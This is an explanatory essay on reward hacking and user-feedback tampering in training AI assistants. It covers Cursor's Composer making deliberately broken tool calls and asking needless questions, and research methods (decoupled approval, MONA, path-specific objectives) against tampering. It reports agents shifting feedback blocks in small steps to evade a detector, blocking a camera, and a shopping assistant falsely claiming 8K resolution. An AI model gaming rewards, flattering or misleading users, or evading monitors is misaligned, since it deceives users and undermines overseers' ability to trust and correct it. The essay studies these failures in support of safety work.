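GitHub Copilot used a separate model to score each situation and showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%, according to a 2022 analysis that the Tab post cites. If that score was the chance of acceptance, as Jackson and colleagues guess, the equivalent rewards would be 0.85 for an accepted suggestion and −0.15 for a rejected one. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a loop like Tab's, built on the open-source coding tool Continue. The loop counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. If someone took 12 seconds to check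 a long suggestion before accepting it, the suggestion would be wrongly labelled as rejected, which favours code that people accept at a glance.

### Broken tool calls

Composer calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor discarded training examples in which a call was invalid. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it received no penalty for a discarded example.

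Training can encourage a behaviour that it never rewarded. If Composer succeeds at a kind of task 10% of the time, a serious attempt earns −0.15 on average under the Tab numbers, so training makes serious attempts less probable. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, so other actions become more probable, including the broken call, which no example ever makes less probable. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer broke the calls deliberately, but this mechanism works without any intention, provided the model can tell which tasks it will probably fail.

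To remedy this, Cursor counted broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call receives the same 0.25 penalty as a failed attempt, a serious attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success.

Discarding data can cause similar trouble in simulated training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, notes that some research groups drop attempts that exceed a maximum length, and that one of them found outputs then grew too quickly. Presumably, a model can avoid the penalty for a failing attempt by running over the limit. In small trials, Cursor saw no benefit from dropping overlong attempts, and kept them.

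### Questions in place of risky edits

The broken calls exploited a gap in how Cursor processed its data. Composer's other way to avoid penalties involved the user. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and at one point it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written.

When the agent makes an edit, the user can keep the code, undo it or complain about it. If the agent asks a question instead, the user normally answers, and there is no new code to keep or undo. Flattery makes a good label more likely, whereas asking a question leaves no edit to label. With Tab's reward values, an edit with a 15% chance of acceptance earns −0.10 on average and a question earns 0, so training favours the question.

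Some of these questions are useful. If the user's answer raises the chance of an acceptable edit from 15% to 60%, the next edit scores 0.35 on average, partly because of the question. But asking a pointless question, which leaves the chance at 15%, scores the same 0 as asking a useful one, and the agent can then ask another.

Jackson and colleagues report that a quirk in the reward function kept this incentive from reversing, so editing would have declined steeply without intervention. The Tab numbers would not have this effect, because they give an edit a higher expected reward than a question once its chance of acceptance passes 25%. The post doesn't explain the quirk, but a reward function that penalises bad edits without rewarding good ones would produce the same result. In that case $a = 0$, the threshold $b/(a+b)$ is 100%, and no edit can have a higher expected reward than a question.

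Meta's thumbs-up model had the opposite bias, since it scored clarifying questions below wordy answers. Whether an assistant learns to ask too many questions or too few depends on what its company measures.

Avoiding risky edits can also make A/B results look better. Suppose 80 of 100 requests are easy and 20 are risky, and users keep 90% of the easy edits and 50% of the risky ones, or 82% overall. If the agent replaces half of the risky edits with questions, users keep 77 of the 90 remaining edits, or 85.6%. That is a relative gain of about 4%, more than Cursor reported, even though no edit is better. Cursor's gain may have a different cause, but the persistence figure is hard to interpret without the number of edits each version made.

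### Monitoring and repairing the reward

Cursor noticed the excess questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, then changed the reward function to stabilise that rate. It has not said what it changed. A simple option would be to subtract a small penalty $c$ from the reward for each question, which lowers the threshold for editing to $0.25 - c$. With a penalty of 0.10, Composer would edit whenever the chance of acceptance was above 15%. The penalty would discourage useful questions too, unless training also rewarded a question when the later edit succeeded. That would mean rewarding Composer for what happens after the current step, which would give it more incentive to influence the user's later behaviour.

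The five-hour cycle makes monitoring urgent. If each version edited 2% less often than the one before, the editing rate would halve in 34 versions, or about a week. A check that compares each version only with its predecessor could miss this decline because each step is small. The short cycle also lets Cursor deploy a repair within hours.

Cursor also tests behaviour in ways that don't depend on users' reactions, so an agent can't raise its score by putting a user in a better mood. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists separate tests for ambiguous requests and for questions that the agent should answer without editing anything. In the talk *Recursive Model Improvement* (AI Engineer, 2026), Lee Robinson of Cursor described tests of when an agent should ask for clarification and when it should trust a user who has already confirmed a decision. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*,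 one CursorBench task includes a user's mistaken assumption about which part of a program is at fault, to test whether the model challenges it.

Cursor made further repairs during simulated training. Composer 2 began to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments, and at times used only the terminal and ignored its other tools. The team monitored for such habits and added rewards to counter them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more precise method for the next model. A single call to a nonexistent tool, among hundreds of tool calls, barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to act without the hint as it would with it. This resembles the method in which a model rescores its reply after reading the user's follow-up, except that the hint comes from the developer,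 so the model can't change it by steering the user.

It is unclear whether the live loop still runs. Neither the Composer 2.5 post nor Cursor's *Presentamos Grok 4.5* mentions it. The latter announces a model trained with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including real exchanges between developers and agents. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product became Grok Build in November.

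### Whether real users catch the cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because any step between the user's reaction and the reward may contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and are less forgiving, so each attempted cheat becomes a bug report. They also argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

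In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Cursor's Naman Jain describes how coding agents inflated their scores on public benchmarks by looking up published fixes. When Cursor blocked the main ways of doing this, Composer 2.5's score on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. A developer who just wants a bug fixed would rarely object to an agent that finds the official fix, so looking up fixes distorts benchmark scores more than it harms anyone.

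Their case for users is weaker because it depends on the reward capturing what users want, which is in doubt. Real people received the unnecessary questions, and any annoyance they felt did not lower the reward enough to stop the questions. Cursor's staff had to catch the problem through monitoring.

Users also can't object to what they don't notice. Let $g$ be the share of edits that are correct, and $n$ the chance that a user notices a faulty edit before Cursor records the label. If users keep every edit that seems fine, the share they keep is

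$$p = 1 - n(1-g)$$

Suppose half of the agent's edits are correct and users notice 80% of the faulty ones. Users then keep 60% of the edits, and with the Tab numbers the average reward is 0.35 per edit. The agent can raise this to 0.55 by getting 75% of its edits right. It can also reach 0.55 while still getting half of its edits wrong, by writing code whose faults users notice only 40% of the time.

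Cursor's argument holds for failures that nobody can miss, such as a program that won't start. Whatever the agent writes, $n$ stays close to 1, so only better code raises the reward. The argument is much weaker for a security hole or an error in a rare case. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but these faults may take months to appear. In Wen and colleagues' study, human judges likewise accepted more wrong programs after the model was trained than before.

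Developers can look for hidden faults with tests that the agent never sees. *SpecBench* (2026), from the company Weco AI, gives a coding agent tests of each feature and withholds others that combine the features as real use would. In a database task, for instance, the visible tests check three query commands separately, and the hidden tests can use all three together. A large gap between the two scores means the agent has passed the visible tests without building working software. If users kept a live-trained agent's edits more often while its score on hidden tests stayed the same, its developers would have reason to suspect that users were missing faults.

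Some dissatisfied users never complain. According to Anthropic, one of Cursor's engineers studies what makes developers quietly switch to another model mid-task. Developers who have switched don't send the old model angry follow-ups, so complaints may fall because dissatisfied users have left.

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before they return to the user. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, since the user would judge a finished result instead of a single edit. This should expose faults that appear only when the parts work together. But the user would also have far more code to review at once and would probably read less of it, so faults in a program that seems to work could become even easier to miss.

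## Decoupled approval as a guard

Cursor's staff could change Composer's reward only after noticing that something was wrong. Six years earlier, DeepMind researchers had proposed a training rule meant to remove the incentive to influence feedback even when nobody notices the influence. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) begins with an automated personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and trains on the answers. The assistant can raise its score by being more useful, but also by turning the user into someone who gives high ratings, or whose preferences follow simple rules and are therefore easy to satisfy. A companion paper, *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), adds the example of an assistant that gets its user hooked on games, which makes the user more predictable, as in Russell's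 argument.

Both papers call this tampering, which means interfering with the feedback instead of doing the task. A weak assistant may be unable to tamper, but the same training would reward tampering in a stronger one. Uesato and colleagues therefore wanted a rule that provably protects against tampering under stated assumptions.

### One action to take, another to ask about

Their method, decoupled approval, trains a system on a supervisor's approval, a judgement of how desirable an action is overall, including its later consequences. Since the judgement already covers the future, the training itself can be myopic. Each step goes as follows:

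1. The system observes the situation $s$.
2. It draws an action $a$ from its current policy $\pi$ and carries it out.
3. It draws another action $k$ from the same policy, independently of $a$, and asks the supervisor about it.
4. The supervisor rates $k$, though the effects of $a$ may distort the rating.
5. Training makes $k$ more or less probable according to the rating. It does nothing with $a$.

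If a supervisor rated every proposed action before the system carried it out, no action could affect its own rating, but the supervisor would have to be available at every step. Decoupled approval can give similar protection by drawing the action to be rated independently of the action taken, and it lets the supervisor answer later.

Here is an invented example. An assistant can send an honest reply that merits a rating of 0.6 or a flattering one that merits 0.4. Receiving flattery puts users in a good mood, and they then add 0.5 to whatever they rate. The observed ratings are:

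| | Asked about the honest reply | Asked about the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Received the honest reply | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Received the flattering reply | 1.1 | 0.9 |

In ordinary training, the user rates only the reply that the assistant sent. The honest reply scores 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9, so the assistant learns to flatter. Decoupled training uses all four combinations of reply sent and reply rated. If the assistant sends each reply half the time, the honest reply averages 0.85 and the flattering one 0.65, so the assistant learns honesty. If it flatters 90% of the time, the averages rise to 1.05 and 0.85. The user's better mood raises both averages equally, so the honest reply keeps its true lead of 0.2.

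The proof is short. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the rating that $k$ merits and $c$ the shift that $a$ causes. The average update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big]$$

where $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$ is the change in the system's parameters that makes $k$ more probable. The last term splits into two separate averages only because $a$ and $k$ are independent. Its final factor is zero, since the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1 and the pushes towards each of them cancel out. What remains is the update that undistorted ratings would have given. In ordinary training $k$ and $a$ are the same action, so the shift is largest exactly when training reinforces the action that caused it, and the term doesn't vanish.

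The proof holds only if the shift is the same whichever action the supervisor rates. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because if tampering replaced every rating with the same number, for example, the assistant could learn nothing from the ratings.

The cancellation also holds only on average and for a fixed policy, which matters for a company that retrains in a closed loop. Suppose the company pools equal numbers of decoupled ratings from an early version that flatters 10% of the time and a later one that flatters 90% of the time. Within each version, the honest reply averages 0.2 higher than the flattering one. In the pooled data, the honest reply averages 0.69 and the flattering reply 0.81, because most ratings of flattery come from the later version, whose users are in a better mood. The company can correct this by giving more weight to ratings of replies that a version seldom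 asks about. In this example, the averages become 0.85 for the honest reply and 0.65 for the flattering one.

Uesato and colleagues found the same problem in their Q-learning version of the method. They tested this version on a tiny task with one good action and one that inflated the feedback, using 100 runs from random starting points. With the reweighting, the learner preferred the good action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs. It did so in 15 runs without the reweighting, and in none with ordinary training on approval.

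### Apples and movable blocks

In most simulators, nothing in the simulated world can interfere with how the reward reaches the learner. REALab, a 3D environment, instead stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks on the floor, so an agent that pushes or carries a block changes its own feedback. Kumar and colleagues compare the blocks to the human user, and moving them to changing the user's preferences or reported opinions.

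In the main task, the agent wanders through a room collecting small apples worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which the agent unlocks by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. They measured performance by the points the agent had really earned:

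| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without reweighting | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
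| Ordinary reinforcement learning, secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row received its reward directly and had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate presumably reflects accidental bumps. The better decoupled agent matched that rate and earned nearly as many points. Two other agents, which learned to imitate a demonstrator, tampered in 8% of episodes and earned 14.0 points, but they also had secure feedback in training. They did much worse when their feedback came through the blocks.

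Most of the improvement came from myopic training on approval, which cut tampering from 78% to 18% before decoupling reduced it to 6%. Because the approval agents were myopic, they did not make detours to reach the blocks and moved one only if they came across it while collecting apples. How much tampering is left for decoupling to prevent therefore depends on how often an agent comes across a chance to tamper during its normal task, and an assistant that answers people has such a chance in every reply.

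The detector caught every episode with tampering when the researchers tried it on an agent that had never trained against it. They then made its alarms part of an agent's reward. That agent learned to shift the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the alarm. Filtering by a second model had a similar weakness in the simulations of gameable users.

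The experiments are good evidence that the method works when its assumptions roughly hold. They provide little evidence about how it would work with human supervisors, because the approval came from a neural network that had already learned the task with a secure reward. Training also took about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. Each agent's results are averaged over only two runs.

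### When reading the reply is what flatters

A supervisor can judge a proposal to push a block before the block moves, but a user has to read a reply to judge it, and reading it produces the flattered mood. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise their own ratings in this way self-aggrandizing, and accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings.

In the example, suppose the extra 0.5 now comes from reading the flattering reply to rate it. That reply gets 0.9 and the honest one 0.6, whichever the assistant sent, so the decoupled assistant learns to flatter, just as the ordinary one does.

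Real flattery probably raises a user's ratings in general and the flattering reply's rating in particular. Let $g$ be the part of the lift that carries over to any rating, and $w$ the part that applies only to the flattering reply. Ordinary training compares $0.4 + g + w$ for the flattering reply with 0.6 for the honest one. Decoupling removes only $g$, so the flattering reply still scores higher if $w$ is above 0.2. With a total lift of 0.5, the honest reply would score higher only if more than 0.3 of the lift came from general good mood. That seems unlikely for a user who has just read that their business plan is brilliant.

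Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method may still work if the system seldom chooses self-aggrandizing actions to begin with. Chat assistants may not meet this condition. In the political-questions simulation, for example, the model tended to agree with its users before it had trained on any of their ratings.

The paper's opening example contains both cases. If a user becomes more generous with ratings, every rating rises by the same amount, and decoupling cancels the increase. Decoupling would not correct for a change in the user's preferences, which raises the ratings of some replies and lowers those of others. Alice, who has stopped caring about her diet, would rate soothing replies higher and reminders lower, whichever reply she had just received.

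A simpler remedy for the effect of general mood is to have users choose between two replies side by side. A good mood raises both replies' scores equally, and the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. But such comparisons still reward the more flattering reply.

Most user signals, such as thanks or requests for another version of a reply, cannot be decoupled because users give them only in response to replies they have received. At Meta, Han and colleagues credited each heart reaction to the reply that received it, which was also the reply that had influenced the user. No deployed assistant is publicly known to use decoupling.

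Decoupled approval seems better suited to a coding agent than to a chatbot. While doing something else, the agent could ask whether the user would want a certain file rewritten, without rewriting it. But the user would have to imagine the result, and Uesato and colleagues expect approval to be harder to give for actions the system doesn't take. The agent could also make the change sound better than it is.

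### Another rater, or a later rating

A company could ask someone other than the flattered user to rate the reply. Praise for a stranger's business plan should affect a hired annotator less. If the praise adds only 0.1 to the annotator's rating, the flattering reply gets 0.5 and the honest one gets 0.6, so training favors the honest reply with or without decoupling.

Decoupled approval works less well against persuasive mistakes. The paid judges in Wen and colleagues' study had no personal stake in the answers, yet they accepted more wrong ones after the models had trained on approval. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) offers a general explanation. The value of advice usually depends on what happens when someone follows it, so a rating given on the spot is partly a prediction. Any rater who has read the reply bases that prediction on beliefs the reply has influenced. A company that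 switches to outside raters also loses information that only the user has, such as whether the code ran.

Liang and colleagues instead collect the rating after the outcome is known. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and exposing people to bad ones is ethically awkward, so they simulate the outcomes. The user, who may also be simulated, talks to the assistant and makes a decision. A separate simulation then generates the consequences, which the rater sees before rating. The assistant's sales talk is not an input to this simulation, so an optimistic reply cannot make the simulated product any better. This holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, because the reply cannot influence its errors.

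Their main test used a shopping assistant. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can learn the features of three products only by asking the assistant, which sees all the features. A purchase that fails the requirement scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and a suitable purchase scores up to 1, depending on the price. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the judge.

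When the assistant trained on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose while the real value to the customer fell below zero. In one case, the assistant claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When it trained on ratings given after the outcome, satisfaction and real value both rose, and the assistant admitted that nothing on offer met the requirement.

Liang and colleagues then tried both kinds of assistant on 200 people recruited online:

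| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, from whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

The assistant that misled its customers did very slightly better on quick ratings, as the first row shows. This should worry anyone who relies on such ratings in an A/B test.

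This is strong evidence for products whose features people can check. It is harder to simulate whether someone should have left their job, and a simulation that gets this wrong would teach the assistant to give the wrong advice, even if the assistant's replies could not influence the simulation. Late ratings also miss some influence. In the experiment with people, those who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating, so an assistant that talked them out of a good purchase would have kept any goodwill it had earned. The simulated booking assistant learned a similar tactic to hide its errors.

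Waiting to collect ratings can even add an incentive to influence users. In the action-advice simulation, users gave their last rating after they had taken a risk and enjoyed it, and the chatbot learned to encourage the risk. Alice would also still be content with her diet a year later.

### MONA and the blocked camera

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite view of outcomes and proposes that the overseer rate each action by predicting how useful it will be, without ever using the observed results. The paper is concerned with future systems that find plans their overseers cannot understand. If ratings depend on how things turn out, training can reinforce such a plan because its results look good, even when the plan has corrupted the evidence.

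In MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), the reward for an action is its immediate reward plus the overseer's forecast of how useful it will be later. Training ignores everything that happens after the action. The system can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance. MONA keeps the short horizon and far-sighted approval of the 2020 proposal but drops the independent draw, so it is closer to the plain approval agents in REALab than to the decoupled ones.

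Farquhar and colleagues tested it on sensor tampering in a small grid, usually four squares by four. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes in. Even if the blocking takes 20 extra steps, the agent loses only 0.2 points and gains 1 from the second box.

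Agents trained with a long horizon learned to block the camera, while those with a horizon of one step and accurate approval pushed in a single box. When the researchers added a lot of noise to the approval, agents with the shortest horizon often failed at the task. Agents with a somewhat longer horizon did better and still didn't block the camera. MONA also trained this behavior out of an agent that had started by blocking the camera every time, so it can work even after an agent has discovered the trick.

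*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact rates for the neural-network agents, from data the MONA team released. The agent with ordinary training blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases, and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%.

These figures have the same limitation as the REALab results. The researchers computed the approval from a policy that already did the task as intended, which most overseers could not do. Heath replaced this approval with approval from simple classifiers trained on examples. The best agent trained this way never used the trick, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and could barely push a box, so it had little opportunity to cheat.

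For chat, MONA would remove the reward for a reply that makes users dependent now so that they give better ratings next month. This holds as long as no outer selection process restores that reward, as population-based training did in the 2020 experiments. But Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot solve sycophancy, which takes only one step, and that the agent still has an incentive to make the rater expect good results. MONA also rules out good plans that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for today's systems, because they consider the risks limited. For now, they advise developers to get better at monitoring for reward hacking.

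## Objectives that ignore gains made by changing the user

Decoupled approval fails when reading a flattering reply is what raises its rating, and MONA fails because flattery takes only one step. Neither method separates a better answer from a better-disposed user. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose to do this directly. They train a system on the reward that its action would have earned if it had not changed the user. (Farquhar later led the work on MONA.)

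### Drawing the incentive

Their proposal starts from a causal influence diagram, which shows a decision and its effects. One node stands for the system's choice, another for the reward, and the rest for whatever lies between them. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. A simple diagram for a chat assistant has four nodes: the reply, the task outcome $S$, the user's disposition $Z$ (their readiness to react well), and the reward. Arrows run from the reply to $S$ and $Z$, and from each of these to the reward.

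A system can have an incentive to control $Z$ only if a directed path, a chain of arrows that all point the same way, leads from its action through $Z$ to the reward. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) proved this for diagrams with a single decision. In its example, a lecturer who wants good test results is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer may have an incentive to control attendance, because the decision affects attendance and attendance affects results. The lecturer has no incentive to control student illness, which the decision can't affect, or the reviews of the lecturer's latest paper, which don't affect the test results.

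A path from the assistant's action through the user's disposition to the reward makes a control incentive possible, but whether one exists depends on the size of the rewards. Suppose the reward is $S + Z$, where $Z$ is the user's disposition. An honest reply has $S = 0.7$ and leaves the user at $Z = 0.2$, for a reward of 0.9. A flattering reply has $S = 0.4$ but raises $Z$ to 0.7, for a reward of 1.1. A control incentive exists if the highest-reward action would earn a different reward when $Z$ alone is set to the value another action would have given it. With $Z$ set to its value under the honest reply, the flattering reply would earn $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$ instead of 1.1, so the assistant has an incentive to control the user's disposition.

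*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues) calls this an instrumental control incentive, because the system gains reward through $Z$. The term excludes influence that is only a side effect, and this exclusion greatly affects how safe the remedy is.

### Delicate state

A company could try to keep the path through $Z$ and reward only good dispositions, but it would have to say how much a user ought to trust the assistant, or which political views a user ought to hold. Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world delicate if it is both subtle, meaning hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. People's political views, for instance, may be subtle because no ranking of them is defensible, or because people don't trust the designers to choose one.

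Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that behaviour aimed at something else is unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable part to a puzzle box that comes apart when someone presses the right spots but survives being fumbled with or even used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them in many directions. The political effects of X's algorithmic feed give some reason to doubt this.

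### Holding the user's disposition at a default

To calculate a path-specific objective, the designers choose a default action $\bar a$, such as a plain answer, and estimate the disposition $Z_{\bar a}$ that it would have produced. They then score every possible reply $a$ with its own task outcome but with the default disposition:

$$U(a) = R(S_a,\, Z_{\bar a})$$

If the default disposition is 0.2, the two replies score as follows:

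| | $S$ | $Z$ | Ordinary reward | Reward with $Z$ held at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Flattering reply | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The flattering reply scores 0.3 lower than the honest one because its answer is worse, and 0.5 higher because it makes the user more receptive. Ordinary training adds the two effects, so it favours flattery by 0.2. The path-specific objective counts only the loss from the worse answer, so it favours honesty by 0.3. Unlike decoupling, it also removes the part of the lift that applies only to the flattering reply, provided the designers have included that part in $Z$.

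The path-specific objective differs from rewarding the assistant for leaving users unchanged. Suppose an excellent reply has $S = 0.9$ and raises $Z$ to 0.6 because the user is pleased to have the problem solved. The path-specific objective gives it 1.1, the highest score of the three. If the company had instead used the ordinary reward minus twice the change in $Z$, the flattering reply would score only 0.1, but the excellent one would score 0.7, below the honest one's 0.9, so the assistant would learn to avoid pleasing users even by helping them.

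Rewarding an assistant for keeping users the same can also give it a reason to interfere. If a user reads about chatbots' mistakes and becomes more sceptical, this reward favours replies that restore the user's earlier trust. The path-specific objective gives no credit for restoring trust or reducing it.

### An ice cream and a news site

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the objective in a small invented world where an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short route. The path-specific agent scores its options as if the person were still in the way, so it gains nothing from pushing and takes the long route.

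If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the shorter path. The researchers usually regard this flexibility as an advantage. When they made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it occasionally pushed the person in by accident and then used the cleared path. The same flexibility is less reassuring in a chat assistant, which could make a user gullible by accident, then treat the gullibility as the new starting point and choose its next reply accordingly.

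Their other test used the toy news recommender from the 2020 experiments. They treated users' interests as delicate but let the recommenders build loyalty, reasoning that a site may fairly win loyalty through good service. The outer selection process used the objective to rank the recommenders by how well they would have done if users' interests had followed a default. The researchers tried three defaults: the interests users started with, the interests they would have developed with random recommendations, and a simple rule in which each user's favourite topic gains a little at every step.

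In 100 runs, all three defaults slowed the change in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and the random recommendations worked marginally better than the others. None added more than 15% to the training time. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, slowed the change at first but increased it in the end.

Interests still drifted in every case, even when the recommendations were random. The simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same topics. Users' interests are therefore not stable in this simulation, and removing the incentive to change them reduces the damage without preventing it. Farquhar and colleagues give a more worrying example, in which the articles that most interest a user also radicalise that user. A recommender with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still show those articles. Similarly,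 an assistant that gives very good answers may lead people to stop checking its work.

### Why the score is hard to calculate

The score for a flattering reply depends on how a user would react if they had read the flattery but were in the mood they would have been in without it. A simulation can run the same user twice, once with the flattering reply and once with the default one, which is impossible with a real user. Farquhar and colleagues accept that experiments cannot measure such effects without further assumptions, unless the effects involve only a single step. In a longer conversation, the first answer affects both how the task goes and how the user feels later. The calculation has to use the actual answer for the task and the default answer for the user's feelings, and no real conversation contains both.

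Data can mislead even within a single step. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes a mobile game in which a system chooses opponents for new players, aiming to get the new players to buy expensive weapons. A longsword and a flashy, more expensive mace are equally good. A player who loses to someone with the mace comes to overrate it, but also starts to learn how to use it. The company could score each choice of opponent as if the player still ranked the weapons equally, while letting the player's knowledge vary.

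In the company's data, the ranking and the knowledge always change together, so a model can attribute sales of the mace to either. If it attributes them to the knowledge, it predicts the sale even with the ranking held fixed, and the system keeps choosing opponents with maces. An assistant's replies may likewise change a user's trust together with the user's belief that the problem is solved. If a company held only trust at its default, its model might attribute all the thanks to the belief.

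More varied data would help tell the two apart, but the estimate could then depend on very unusual people. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on how this artist behaves.

In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers who developed the diagrams agreed that a system without a control incentive may still influence people as a side effect. Another commenter gave an example where the method does help. A site suggests five posts, one at a time, and users leave the first time they don't click. They click on a cat post 50% of the time. They click on a first panda post 40% of the time, but those who click become so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post. Five panda posts bring an average of 2.0 clicks, and five cat posts bring 0.97.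 If the site calculates as though users' opinions never changed, its estimate for the panda posts is only 0.66, so it shows cat posts. The commenter added that if every available post changes people's opinions, the site will change them whichever calculation it uses.

For a similar recommender, Carey and colleagues suggest learning to predict clicks from users who have each seen only one post, since earlier posts can't have changed them. This leaves much less data to train on. In chat, the same approach would remove the effect of earlier replies on the user but not the effect of flattery in the reply the user is rating.

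### Choosing the default

In the calculation with $S + Z$, the choice of default doesn't affect which reply scores highest, because it adds the same amount to every score. The default does matter when users with different dispositions want different replies. Suppose a sceptical user would rate an answer with sources 0.8 and a short answer without them 0.4, while a trusting user would rate the same answers 0.5 and 0.7. Training then favours the answer with sources if the default is sceptical, and the short answer if it is trusting.

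The obvious default for a company is the previous version of its assistant, since the company already knows how users react to it. In a closed loop, this could let influence build up. If each version made users slightly more trusting as a side effect, the next version's default would already include that extra trust, and the assistant might gradually stop giving sources. Farquhar and colleagues prefer a default policy that the designers have reason to trust. For an assistant, that could be a fixed, plain-spoken model, though the company would still have to predict how users would have changed after months of using it.

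The designers also have to draw the diagram and decide which parts of it are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues call this a complicated ethical decision. A company could reasonably treat a user's trust as delicate and their satisfaction as acceptable to influence, but a flattering reply changes both.

### Related methods for language models

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* applied path-specific objectives to small games in which one player sends a report to another.

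In a war game from that 2023 paper, the researchers cut the path from the sender's report to the other player's decision during training. The sender could then gain only from the direct payoff of its report, so it learned to report honestly. The same cut would be drastic for an assistant, because it would get no credit when its advice improved a user's decision.

Other methods for language models hold something fixed, but not the user's disposition. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trains a reward model to ignore a misleading feature of the reply, such as its length. Doing this exactly would require pairs of replies that differ only in that feature, which are very hard to write, so the method uses a weaker statistical condition. *Resist and Update* (2026) works on the model's internal state while it answers. It estimates what the model would report if it had no incentive to favor a particular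 answer, and keeps the internal signals behind the model's answer and stated confidence close to those estimates. The model then resists pressure but still responds to evidence. This worked in three families of models and also on a test of sycophancy. The method could make a trained assistant less sycophantic, but it doesn't change which behavior users' reactions reward in training.

A company that wanted to hold users' dispositions at a default would also need a reward model that responds sensibly to information about users. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) gives reason to doubt that current ones do. Reward models gave identical replies different scores depending on the user's described psychological state, and that state accounted for 7 to 30% of the variation in scores. One model scored replies highest when the user was described as anxious and distressed, while another scored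 them lowest. The result of holding a user's mood at "calm" could therefore depend on which reward model the company used.

### Which version of the user should count

Choosing a default disposition means choosing which version of the user gets to judge the assistant. In the 2024 paper that introduced Alice and her diet, Carroll and colleagues study this choice in its own right. They extend the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which actions change the state of the world and earn rewards, by adding the person's cognitive state, $\theta$. This covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects the person's judgement. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change $\theta$. Over $H$ steps, the total reward is

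$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world and $a_t$ the action. The sum has no definite value until someone decides which $\theta$ should judge each step.

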